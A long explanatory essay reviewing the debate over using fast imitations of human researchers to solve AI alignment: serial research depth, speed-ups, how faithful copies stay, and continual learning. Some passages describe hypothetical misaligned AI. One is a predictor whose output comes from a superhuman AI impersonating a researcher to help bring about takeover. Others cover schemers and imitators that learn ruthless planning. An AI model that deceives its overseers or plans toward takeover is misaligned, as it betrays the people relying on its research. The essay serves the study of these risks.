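According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, like Leike, thinks that enough effort could solve the problem. Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination, together with significant investment in safety, could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how much people try. Imitators could supply much of that effort, but not the international coordination that may give them time to work.

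Not all developers describe their plans this way. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disputes the common claim that every company's safety plan is to have AIs do the alignment work. He compares using AIs as researchers to hiring more staff, which helps get work done but nobody would call a safety plan.

### Empirical research first

Carlsmith gives the most developed version of the optimists' case. He proposes that developers first automate empirical research, because experiments help them tell good work from bad. They would then use a huge amount of this research to learn when they can trust AIs with conceptual research.

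Carlsmith argues that people may be able to build an AI that can do conceptual research without first doing much of that research themselves, just as they would not necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP needs no major conceptual advances that experiments cannot check, though he assumes that the whole path to a safe superintelligence will require them.

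One of his examples shows how the first stage could help the second. Suppose people can check an AI's answers to problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train it on problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it also does well on difficulty 2, which gives some evidence of how well it would do on difficulty 3. Developers could test an imitator of Bob similarly, by training it on his early work, giving it the problems he took up later, and comparing its work with his.

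Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research has some practical advantages too. Researchers can observe and alter AI models much more freely than neuroscientists can observe and alter brains, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. These experiments also often need much less computing power than experiments aimed at making AI more capable. He warns that this could change if researchers had to repeat the first stage of training, which takes a lot of computing power, in many different ways to find out whether it produces schemers.

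Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar order for a different reason. He sees automated empirical research mainly as a way to avoid catastrophe until conceptual research can finish solving alignment.

Doing the two stages one after the other leaves fewer serial years for the conceptual stage. If the empirical stage took four months of a six-month interim, the conceptual stage would have two months, or about four serial years at a speed-up of 25. A developer that already trusted its imitations of conceptual researchers could start them on the first day and get the full 12.5 serial years. Most developers would probably want the evidence from the empirical stage before trusting them that much.

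### Imitating a person who keeps learning

A researcher who works on a problem for ten years picks up new mathematics, drops old habits and forms new concepts. A copy that only reproduced what she knew on the day she was recorded would fall behind her. Cohen's ideal policy avoids this in theory, because each action can depend on the entire history, including everything learned from it. But a neural network with frozen weights can use only as much of that history as it can take in and make sense of.

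Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked what would follow if developers solved this problem. In an exchange with Wyeth, he supposed that they had a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, that the way humans learn and think was somewhere in that family, and that they could search it for the algorithm matching an adult called Joe. This would give them an imitation of Joe that learns as he does. Byrnes asked whether they would then already be done, since they could run a million copies at 100 times speed and have them work together on alignment or another way of averting the danger. He thought this was simpler than Wyeth's step-by-step scheme and at least as likely to work.

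If the speed-up is 100-fold, Byrnes's copies would do 50 million research-years of work in six months, with each copy working through 50 serial years. Both figures are twice those in the high case estimated earlier.

Byrnes deliberately left open whether his assumptions were plausible. He was challenging anyone who grants them all but still rejects the plan to say what a million Joes would fail to do in 50 years. Wyeth replied that an imitation might not stay faithful for very long periods, and that people will eventually want a way to go beyond human level.

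### How large the task can be

Nobody knows how many research-years alignment needs. Hubinger illustrates the uncertainty with a graph by Chris Olah that shows three probability distributions over how hard AI safety might be. The optimists' view requires human-level research to solve at least the first step before stronger systems are built, even if the problem as a whole is hard.

*What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* frames the first requirement in terms of bits of optimisation, where each bit doubles the chance of hitting the target. If a future model privately concluded that humanity had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving AGI on its current path, humanity would need five bits to survive (2⁵ = 32). According to the post, imitating humans provides only a limited number of bits, so imitation is less likely to be enough when the starting chance is small.

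How much the copies could improve on 1 in 32 depends on why the chance is so low. It might be that any single research effort needs luck, and that separate efforts have separate luck. The chance that at least one of n efforts succeeds is then

1 − (31/32)ⁿ

This comes to 64 percent for 32 efforts and 96 percent for 100. A developer with 200,000 copies could run 100 teams of 2,000 each, but would still have to recognise which team had succeeded. Leike asked a similar question, about what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future model would look like. A good choice of one idea from a million provides about 20 bits of information.

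The low chance might instead reflect doubt about whether researchers of human ability can solve the problem at all. All 100 teams would then succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay at 1 in 32. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. If no amount of work at the level of the best human experts is enough, even with help from somewhat more capable AIs, he thinks the remaining options are to refrain from building superintelligence or to look for ways to enhance human researchers, such as brain emulation.

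A third possible reason for low odds is that there are too few researchers and too little time. Imitators would help most with this problem, and joshc relies on it to explain why human-like AIs could succeed where he grants that human researchers might not. His 10,000 emulated researchers, working at ten times human speed, would do 50,000 research-years of work in six months. The middle case estimated earlier would do 50 times as much work, but its researchers would have only 12.5 serial years, compared with 5 for joshc's. The larger fleet therefore makes much less difference if the first step of alignment contains a long chain of dependent work.

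## The view that alignment needs long chains of dependent thought

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks that alignment contains long chains of dependent work. He used a toy model to argue this while criticizing researchers who speed up AI progress and say that their work helps alignment even more. In his view, they use up years that alignment needs and produce work that many people could have done in parallel.

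### Soares's thousand person-years

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic workforce would be 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years form four chunks that each take at least 25 years, however many people work on them.

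Soares chose the figures to illustrate his point and says his real picture is more complex, so 1,000 person-years is not an estimate of how much work alignment needs.

Forty people could finish the whole project in 25 years, with four taking the long chunks and the other 36 each doing five of the 180 short ones. A million people could finish the short chunks in five years, but the project would still take 25 because of the long chunks.

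If AGI is 26 years away, the project has one year to spare. A discovery that brings AGI two years closer would then leave the project a year short, even if the discovery also completed all 900 years of the parallel work.

Soares considers the objection that the last few years before AGI will contain far more researcher-years than earlier ones, because the best minds and the most money will have moved to alignment by then. He answers that this helps only if little of the work has to happen in sequence. His answer applies equally to a plan that relies on many imitators, but less clearly to one that relies on fast imitators.

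### Why some steps might take decades

Soares expects the work that needs long chains of dependent thought to be theoretical, such as developing a general understanding of minds and optimisation, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. His clearest example of parallel work is studying the first artificial minds. With good enough tools for looking inside one, many people working together might learn what it was thinking and how, though he doubts the tools will get that good. As a rule of thumb, he thinks alignment work can be done more in parallel the closer it stays to observing how present systems behave. This roughly matches the division between empirical and conceptual research.

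He expects such long chunks because of the history of mathematics and physics, where some advances seem to need one person to withdraw for several years and rebuild a field's concepts. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. A commenter had the impression that collaborators greatly amplified both men's work. If so, other people could do part of the work, but it still took years.

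Other advances take longer than a career. In Soares's reading of history, fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. Learning the flawed framework still gives students enough technical skill to see the problem clearly, and some of them are young enough to find a new angle and replace the framework. He quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. If alignment requires three of these cycles, Soares doubts that a field of any size could complete them in five years, and even 25 seems fast to him.

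Another commenter thought that difficult new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and could not think of any group that had shortened that time. He estimated that alignment would need at least 25 more years.

This history is only weak evidence about fast copies. No field has had researchers who worked at 50 times normal speed, so nobody can tell how much of those decades researchers spent thinking and how much they spent waiting for instruments or a new generation.

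### Researchers who do not stack

Soares also worries that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Highly skilled people stack if a team with four times as many of them finishes in about a quarter of the time. He says that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes do little for each other, and that adding John Wentworth (johnswentworth in the thread about Bob) doesn't really speed up either. Each newcomer with enough vision and drive to lead sets off in a new direction. Soares has tried a few ways of getting such people to lead research in the same direction, but none worked.

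His explanation is that the space of possible solutions is enormous. Few people have an intuition that guides them towards a plausible one, and those who do rarely share it. Good partners and support staff might make a visionary about twice as fast. In a second toy model, which he calls crappy, every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. In that model, adding more visionaries saves no time.

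Copying a researcher would remove part of this difficulty. Copies of Christiano would share his intuitions, so a hundred of them could work on his programme without having to persuade one another. They would still need 30 years of serial work if the programme's steps had to be done in order.

Several people replied to Soares that trying separate approaches helps even when researchers can't speed up a single approach by working on it together, because some paths are probably much shorter than others. One commenter replaced the fixed 30 years with a random time that averages 30 years, assuming that a vision that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding each year. If n visionaries work separately, the expected wait for the first success is then 30/n years, or one year for thirty visionaries, the same as if they had combined their efforts perfectly on one vision.

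One of Yudkowsky's examples could support either side. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a simple function, and researchers took decades to move from the S-shaped sigmoid function to the ReLU, which just replaces negative numbers with zero. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that simple solutions which work reliably come too late. But the delay alone doesn't show that the ReLU depended on a long chain of earlier steps. The idea may just have had a small chance of occurring to anyone in a given year, in which case more researchers would probably have found it sooner.

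The two toy models can also be combined. Suppose every path takes at least m years and 30 years on average, and the time beyond the minimum is random in the same way as before. The expected wait for the first success is then

m + (30 − m) ÷ n

If m is 10, twenty visionaries would wait 11 years on average, and a thousand would wait just over 10 years. At a speed-up of 25, imitators of the twenty would need a little over five months on average, which fits inside a six-month interim. Imitators of a single visionary would need 14 months on average.

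Twenty copies of one visionary would probably all follow the same path. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr, because copies share the same biases. Copies of one researcher should therefore build on each other's work well, while imitations of different researchers should search more widely. A developer with 200,000 copies could get some of both benefits, for example by running 10,000 copies of each of twenty people.

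Alignment researchers' failure to build on each other's work may come partly from the habits of one small community. A commenter pointed out that conventional academia forces researchers to build on earlier work, while the online forums where much alignment research appears reward people for inventing their own frameworks. A developer could tell its copies to build on each other's results, but faithful imitations of people who dislike doing this might do it badly.

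### Does safety work parallelize worse than other AI work?

Years earlier, Yudkowsky (2013) had made a related argument about the whole field of AI in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He compared work on friendly AI (FAI), meaning advanced AI that would be good for humanity, with work that leads to unfriendly AI. He expected friendly AI to need more mathematics and insight, while the builders of unfriendly AI could cobble together many pieces and get more out of brute computing power. Putting more people and money into both would therefore help unfriendly AI more.

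He thought the most likely reason for failure was the "total serial research depth" of the theory that friendly AI needs. That theory would have to explain how an AI can improve itself while keeping its goals stable. He therefore preferred worlds with slower economic growth, where unfriendly AI might arrive in 2055 instead of 2035.

If Yudkowsky is right, capabilities would advance faster than safety even at a developer that divided its copies equally between the two, because each extra copy would add more to capabilities work than to safety work.

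Christiano replied that the argument relied on five separate claims, including that a theory of stable goals decides whether AI turns out friendly and that the main difficulty in developing one is serial depth. He didn't see how anyone could give any of the five more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1 percent. He compared the argument to one about a dam that is safe only if its builders understand it well beforehand. He thought it would be odd to conclude that adding people makes the builders less likely to understand the dam in time, on the grounds that someone might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. He thought important problems in AI could get solved in many ways, some of which would benefit from more parallel work.

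Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost anything, even an event that has already happened, look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, or roughly 67 to 80 percent, that friendly AI depends on insights that are hard to find in parallel. He thought the case for the opposite view, that friendly AI parallelizes better, was even weaker.

Neither of them had measurements, and the other comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* don't settle the question. One commenter noted that institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians do some normally serial work in parallel. Another suspected that progress in computer chips was limited more by serial work than safety research was, because chip research already had as much money as it could use.

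*Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* quotes a later podcast interview in which Christiano said that speeding up all of AI together would be roughly neutral for the long term. The person quoting him took this to reject Yudkowsky's claim. Christiano doesn't mention parallel work in the quoted passage, so his reply about the dam is better evidence of his view.

Soares's critics and defenders came closer to agreeing about engineering. One critic pointed out that all his examples came from mathematics or theory. Engineering, the critic said, can be done much more in parallel, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that once somebody does, enormous numbers of engineers could work in parallel on implementing and improving the idea.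 On this view, most of the parallel work comes after the long chains of dependent thought, and large numbers of copies would be most useful near the end.

### The toy model with fast copies

An imitator with a speed-up of s finishes a 25-year chunk in 25 ÷ s calendar years. The table applies this to Soares's figures.

| Speed-up | One five-year chunk | One 25-year chunk | Four 25-year chunks in a row |
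|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
| 25 | 2.4 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 50 | 1.2 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 125 | 15 days | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 450 | 4 days | 20 days | 2.7 months |

Adding copies does not shorten a 25-year chunk. If the four long chunks can run side by side, 40 copies with a speed-up of 50 would finish the toy project in six months, while 200,000 copies with a speed-up of 5 would take five years. The middle case estimated earlier, with 200,000 copies and a speed-up of 25, would take a year, and nearly all of its copies would be idle. The low case would take ten years, although it would supply 25 times the necessary research-years in the first six months. Only the high case and its faster variant would finish within six months, and the high case would take the full six.

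Soares doesn't say that any of the long chunks has to wait for another. If each chunk needed the results of the one before, the project would include 100 years of serial work. Ten copies would then be enough to keep up with the rest of the work, but they would need a speed-up of 200 to finish in six months. The high case would take two years. The speculative variant that runs fewer copies at a speed-up of 450 would finish in under three months.

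The defender's point about engineering would lengthen the chain a little. If none of the parallel work could start until the theory was complete, that work would add at least five serial years. The required speed-up would rise from 50 to 60 if the long chunks ran at the same time, and from 200 to 210 if they ran one after another.

Soares's complaint about wasted time becomes more serious once fast imitators exist. At a speed-up of 50, each month before stronger systems arrive gives an imitator more than four years of consecutive thought. A developer that released a stronger system two months early would therefore take away about eight years of it.

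### Thinking time and fresh minds

If the 25 years in each chunk are years of thought, a high enough speed-up answers the objection. At a speed-up of 50, a copy that needed five years alone to rebuild the concepts of its field could finish in about five weeks, provided it can keep learning throughout and doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher and forecaster, made a similar point in her reply to Yudkowsky, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided between them, and can get further before someone new takes over and has to start learning from scratch. She compared this to slowing down time, and argued that growth should therefore help work that is hard to parallelize. Her argument fits imitators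 better than economic growth, because her examples of growth, robotic cars and better coffee lids, save researchers only a little time each day, while a speed-up of 50 applies to the thinking itself.

Grace sees the replacement of one generation of researchers by the next as a loss, because knowledge disappears with the people who had it, but Soares sees it as also how a field gets rid of a bad framing. Copies of today's researchers would share today's framings and would never retire. If those framings are all subtly wrong, the copies could spend 25 serial years building on a mistake.

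A developer could try to get fresh minds by recording capable students before they absorb the field's assumptions, then having imitators of them study the previous cohort's work. If each cohort needed ten years to learn the framework and find its flaws, three cohorts would take 30 serial years, or about seven months at a speed-up of 50. This would require imitators that learn as young people do, because nobody has recordings of students who grew up with theories that don't exist yet.

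Another option is to make the copies think differently from one another. Trammell says instances of present models are much less diverse than human research teams, which he calls a severe limitation. But neural networks are far more malleable than brains, and he expects further training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. However, if a developer altered a copy of Bob until it no longer thought like him, nobody could assume it had kept his honesty.

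Imitating a wide range of existing people would avoid this problem. This would help if someone alive today, even someone outside the field, could find the right framing, but it would help less if Soares is right that the crucial intuitions may come only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts.

### Guesses at the total

Published guesses about how much work alignment needs are rough. Carlsmith writes that working out how to build superintelligence safely is "plausibly a huge amount of difficult work", but gives no number. *How hard a problem is alignment* considers whether the task is about as large as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, or is closer to impossible. Society could afford an Apollo-sized effort, but if the task is impossible, the essay argues, the only rational course is to enforce a pause before anyone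 builds AGI or superintelligence.

At an assumed $400,000 per research-year, Apollo's $200 billion would pay for roughly 500,000 research-years. The middle case would supply that many in about five weeks. Apollo also took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the first landing, and eight serial years take about four months at a speed-up of 25. An alignment problem as large and as long as Apollo would therefore fit inside a six-month interim, if fast thinking could replace all the building and testing.

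Another measure is the time humanity would take to build an AGI it was confident was safe, divided by the time it would take to build any AGI. By one informal estimate, frontier AI companies think this ratio is around 1.1 to 1.5, while many researchers at places such as MIRI give significant weight to 2 or more. If an AGI of any kind were ten years away, a safe one would take one to five years longer on the companies' view, and at least ten years longer at a ratio of 2 or more. At a speed-up of 25, ten extra years of pure thought would take just under five months.

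Some researchers doubt that alignment takes a fixed amount of work. They think ordinary machine learning research can make the worst kinds of misalignment much less likely, and that much of this research becomes easier once there are powerful AIs to experiment on. If so, more research would keep lowering the risk, but there would be no set number of years after which the problem was solved.

Yudkowsky and Soares have also guessed at the time needed, in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about artificial superintelligence (ASI). They write that humanity would probably solve the problem in a hundred years if it had unlimited retries. Without retries, they expect that even three hundred years of developing theory would very likely end in the wrong answer.

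Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the history of astronomy. By the year 500, scholars had agreed that the Sun goes around the Earth, and the idea survived until Galileo saw moons going around Jupiter through his telescope. Earlier astronomers could not have made that observation just by thinking faster. In alignment, the corresponding evidence would come from making an AI radically smarter and seeing what happens. They think nobody would survive to correct the theory if it was wrong.

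At a speed-up of 450, copies could do three hundred years of theory in eight months, but on this view their conclusions would probably still be wrong. The optimists' plan to align only a slightly more capable successor partly addresses this problem, because each new system would provide evidence before the next one arrived. Whether the plan works depends on how much people can learn about fatal mistakes from survivable ones.

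## The view that imitations fail before they have done enough

The estimates of serial years assume that a copy keeps acting like the person it imitates for as long as it runs. Even supporters of imitation doubt it would do so indefinitely. Critics think it would stop early, or that nobody will build a good enough copy in time.

### Runs longer than a life

When Byrnes asked why a developer with a million fast Joes would not already be done, Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years. A run that long would take the imitator far from anything in its training data. It isn't even clear what a correct imitation would do, since nobody has lived for 1,000 years.

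At Byrnes's speed-up of 100, Joe would need ten calendar years to reach that age. In a six-month interim he would live 50 years, so Wyeth's example overstates what the plan requires. But 50 years is longer than most careers, and Joe would spend them mostly with other Joes. Nobody has recorded how a person behaves in those conditions either.

Suppose a copy stays faithful for at most F serial years. Then

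serial years available = the smaller of F and (speed-up × interim)

The table applies this to a six-month interim, using the speed-ups from the earlier estimates.

| Copies stay faithful for | Speed-up 2.5 | Speed-up 25 | Speed-up 50 | Speed-up 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 1.25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 years | 1.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
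| No limit | 1.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 225 |

The limit doesn't reduce the total number of research-years, because a developer can replace each copy with a fresh one before it goes wrong. Wyeth thought that running a person for shorter times on many problems at once would still be powerful, though presumably much less capable than AI that is easier to build. But the limit does cap the benefit of speed for long chains of thought. If copies stay faithful for ten years, a speed-up above 20 doesn't lengthen the longest chain, and no copy could finish one of the 25-year chunks in Soares's toy model.

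### Frozen copies and learning copies

Byrnes himself makes the most detailed case that the limit is low, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines training a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the moves of a program that is learning Atari Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let it play.

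Byrnes grants that copying a learner at one moment is easy, but he doubts that the frozen transformer could keep improving as the program would. The program improved by changing its own weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power, like Cohen's, could do this because its candidate explanations would include the program's own learning rule.

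He thinks the same is true of people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. It can't imitate the learning in between, or at least not in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

In his exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes turned this into a test. AlphaZero is a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Developers could record its progress up to a rating of 2500 (grandmaster level), train an imitator on the record, and freeze it. They would then see whether the frozen imitator could continue the improvement to 3500, far above any human. Byrnes felt very strongly that it could not. Wyeth at first agreed, but then said a future imitator could if it had the same game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have.

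A developer could also let the copy keep changing its weights as it works. But the argument that imitation is safe applies only to what the copy learned by imitating, and Byrnes objects that whatever drives the new learning may also change what the copy wants. If developers train a Pac-Man player to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts, and then let it keep learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind.

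Wyeth replies that the copy should learn only the way the person does. The outer layer of training would reward only accurate imitation, and the model inside would update itself in whatever way best matched the human. A copy of Bob would still change over ten years, but only as Bob would have changed. This would avoid the Pac-Man problem if developers could find Bob's way of learning. Byrnes thinks searching for it is impractical, because testing each candidate method means running a whole learning process.

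Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) seems to be a poor substitute for human learning. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland gave people and language models the same new material. The people learned and generalised well, while the fine-tuned models largely failed to generalise and relied more on prior expectations. A copy that initially matched Bob perfectly could therefore read the same papers as Bob and come away with different ideas.

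### Notes instead of memory

A model with frozen weights can still write things down and read them later. Byrnes thinks this isn't enough, and uses a second thought experiment to explain why. Someone trains a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then gives the model several linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

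Linear algebra's concepts build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. For each token it writes, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to work through the whole chain of concepts. A student would need weeks or months to do this, but her brain changes as she reads, so she can build on what she understood the day before, whereas the model starts every token with the same weights. Nobody has run this experiment.

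One commenter replied that the model can write out what it has understood and read it back, which removes the limit on the number of steps, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another textbook, and he doubts that any textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass. The commenter became a little less confident, but said that automating AI research may not require concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because models have already learned the relevant statistics and machine learning. This is a fair defence of automated empirical research, but it helps much less with conceptual alignment research, which needs concepts that nobody has yet.

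People at AI companies have been more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that continual learning may not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. But companies want agents that get better at their jobs, and a method that achieves this would not necessarily make a copy of Bob develop as Bob would.

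### How long present agents can work

The closest measurement of how long models can work before failing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours.

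METR extended its measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Steinhardt had guessed that by 2030 models would do the equivalent of several days of human work without a reset.

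If that pace continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, or one research-year, in about 20 months. It would reach 12.5 research-years, the serial supply in the middle case, about 13 months after that.

The starting point is uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

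A larger problem with reading these horizons as values of F is that they record whether an agent finished a task, and an agent can finish a week-long task in a way no particular person would. They also come from agents that learned much of their skill through reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. An imitator of a good researcher might be better than these agents at such work and worse at long programming tasks.

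A success rate of one half is also far too low for a long chain. If every one of the 625 working weeks in 12.5 research-years had to go right, a copy would need a 99.9 percent chance of success each week to have an even chance of finishing. Real research doesn't require every week to go right, because researchers notice mistakes and go back. But a copy that had slowly stopped thinking like Bob might not notice the change.

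### A limited number of bits

The argument that imitation supplies only a limited number of bits of optimisation, each of which doubles the chance of success, comes from Wentworth. It concerns how far a model's results can go beyond existing work. A starting chance p needs

log₂(1/p) bits

to become a near certainty, which is 5 bits for a chance of 1 in 32 and about 20 for one in a million.

Wentworth expects a limit mainly because people who propose imitation usually mean a predictor. They would prompt a language model for, say, a post that Wentworth will publish in 2050. The model then has to predict what the world's text will look like in 2050. If it predicts badly, it returns something like his present work. If it predicts well and puts the chance of an AI takeover before 2050 at 31 in 32, the most likely author of the post is a superhuman AI pretending to be Wentworth. If posts under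 his name were equally common in futures with and without a takeover, 97 percent of them would come from such an AI. Its text may influence readers in ways that help bring the takeover about.

A simulation of Wentworth would instead place him in a calm setting with no threat of takeover and work out, step by step, what he would think and write over the next 25 years. The result would not depend on what the outside world is like in 2050. A prompt can't produce this, because it only selects among futures to which the model already gives some probability, and the calm setting is not one of them.

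Telling the model to assume that AI never takes over doesn't solve the problem either, if that outcome was very unlikely to begin with. When only one future in a million avoids takeover, most of the exceptions involve something strange, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike that ends AI development, and hardly any involve researchers working quietly for 25 years. Users would have to describe the world they wanted in great detail, and Wentworth expects the model to become less reliable the further that world is from its training data.

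A commenter objected that an improbable world can still be easy to imagine. Any exact sequence of rainy and sunny days over several weeks is very improbable, but a model can easily take it as given. Users might even choose weather that would change turnout in a few key districts enough to elect politicians who would regulate AI strictly. The commenter admitted that the model might begin to give weight to the possibility that an AI was controlling the weather. The example still weakens Wentworth's argument, because it shows that a less likely world doesn't necessarily take more work for the model to predict.

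An imitator trained on what Bob does in a given situation, and never asked for text from a future date, should avoid much of this trouble. Wyeth takes this approach in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, where he says the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the model has to predict only the person and not the rest of the world. Developers would have to construct the learning environment very carefully, and he doesn't know how hard that would be. Even if they succeeded, Bob's copy would still need to have ideas that Bob has never had. This part of Wentworth's objection applies to every kind of imitator.

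In terms of the supply formulas, Wentworth's limit leaves the copies, the speed-up and the interim unchanged and caps how much they can achieve. If imitation supplies at most b bits, then

chance of success ≤ 2^b × p

Five bits would raise a one-in-a-million chance only to about 1 in 31,000. Once the copies have reached that limit, extra research-years make no difference.

Wentworth nevertheless considers this the best of the simple alignment ideas. If human-level models arrived next month and nobody could delay their release, he would want people to ask them for future alignment research, starting with near-future dates and reading each result before going further. The pace would then depend on how fast people could read. If they spent a week on each batch, they could get through 26 batches in a six-month interim.

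### Waking up on the same day

One proposed repair is to simulate a researcher who repeatedly wakes up on the same date. Each time, he finds a written record of all his earlier work but remembers none of it. The model therefore never has to predict the distant future or imitate a man who has lived for centuries. It can also occasionally question the real researcher to check whether its predictions are still accurate. Some danger remains if an AI might take over during the period that the simulation repeats, but the scheme's proposer thought this a milder problem.

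The cost is that the researcher has to relearn his own results every time. If each session lasts L and he needs a time r to absorb the notes, he has only part of the session for new work:

productive share = 1 − r/L

If each session lasts a month and the copy spends a week of it reading notes, the copy completes about 9.4 serial years of work instead of 12.5. The reading takes longer as the theory grows, and once the notes take a month to understand, progress stops, however fast the copy runs. A developer can postpone this by lengthening the sessions, but only up to the point where the copy stops being faithful.

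Yudkowsky raised a harsher version of this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Christiano had suggested building a capable system out of many imitated people who each worked for a single day. Yudkowsky asked how people who knew only arithmetic in the morning and could reach algebra by evening would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that has no simple everyday analogy. He suspected that they could do it only by carrying out steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then give no assurance about what the program did. Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks. Longer sessions would help, but according to Yudkowsky, Christiano had chosen a day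 because developers could not collect enough examples of people working for a month.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* is more hopeful about written notes, reporting that newer models use their stored memories more successfully and predicting that such notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also describes how one model, Kimi K2.5, treats notes at the start of its input as important even when they are irrelevant to the task. A researcher who woke up to a century of his own notes would need to be able to decide that they were wrong, but a copy of him with Kimi's tendency might keep building on them.

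### Whether good copies arrive in time

Replying to the Bob example under Hubinger's post, Yudkowsky said that nobody will have a copy of Bob faithful enough to do the work of an army of Bobs, in the way Bob would do it, until many years after the world has otherwise ended. He said the imperfect copies available before then will kill everyone if developers scale them up to do vast amounts of work. Harris took this to mean that the copying is a bigger risk than Bob's character, even if the copying errors are random. Yudkowsky said that was closer to his view, and added that sufficiently complicated uses of Bob would break even a perfect copy.

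He expects the delay because imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. It would be harder to build a Go program that a scholar could not tell from Shusaku, a great Japanese player of the nineteenth century, than to build one that could beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Similarly, an AI that could imitate a researcher perfectly would probably have to be smarter than the researcher. Somebody would therefore build a dangerous AI before anyone built a perfect imitator, and the would-be imitator might itself be the dangerous AI.

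Yudkowsky thinks some imperfect copies would be fairly safe, such as one that developers knew was exactly like Christiano except five IQ points duller. He doesn't think the same of a copy that merely passed for human in conversation, because it could do harm in any way that people failed to detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. His plan relied instead on a smarter overseer that could inspect a weaker system's reasoning, and he hoped to ensure that errors would make the system less competent but not malicious.

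*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes one way a small error in imitation could become dangerous. People plan, so a good imitator will learn to plan, but it may not plan exactly as people do. A person might look only a few years ahead or be satisfied once a goal is mostly met, while the imitator learns to plan without those limits. Krueger was very uncertain how much this mattered and allowed that the mistakes might be harmless.

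Cohen answered this in the discussion under his own proposal. He argued that the recorded people never tried to take over the world, so the evidence would immediately rule out any candidate policy that plans ruthlessly for some inhuman goal. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he pictured a real neural network learning to plan in general first and the human restrictions on it later, with a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter include Krueger's argument among the six they reject. Even a safe copy, though, could arrive too late.

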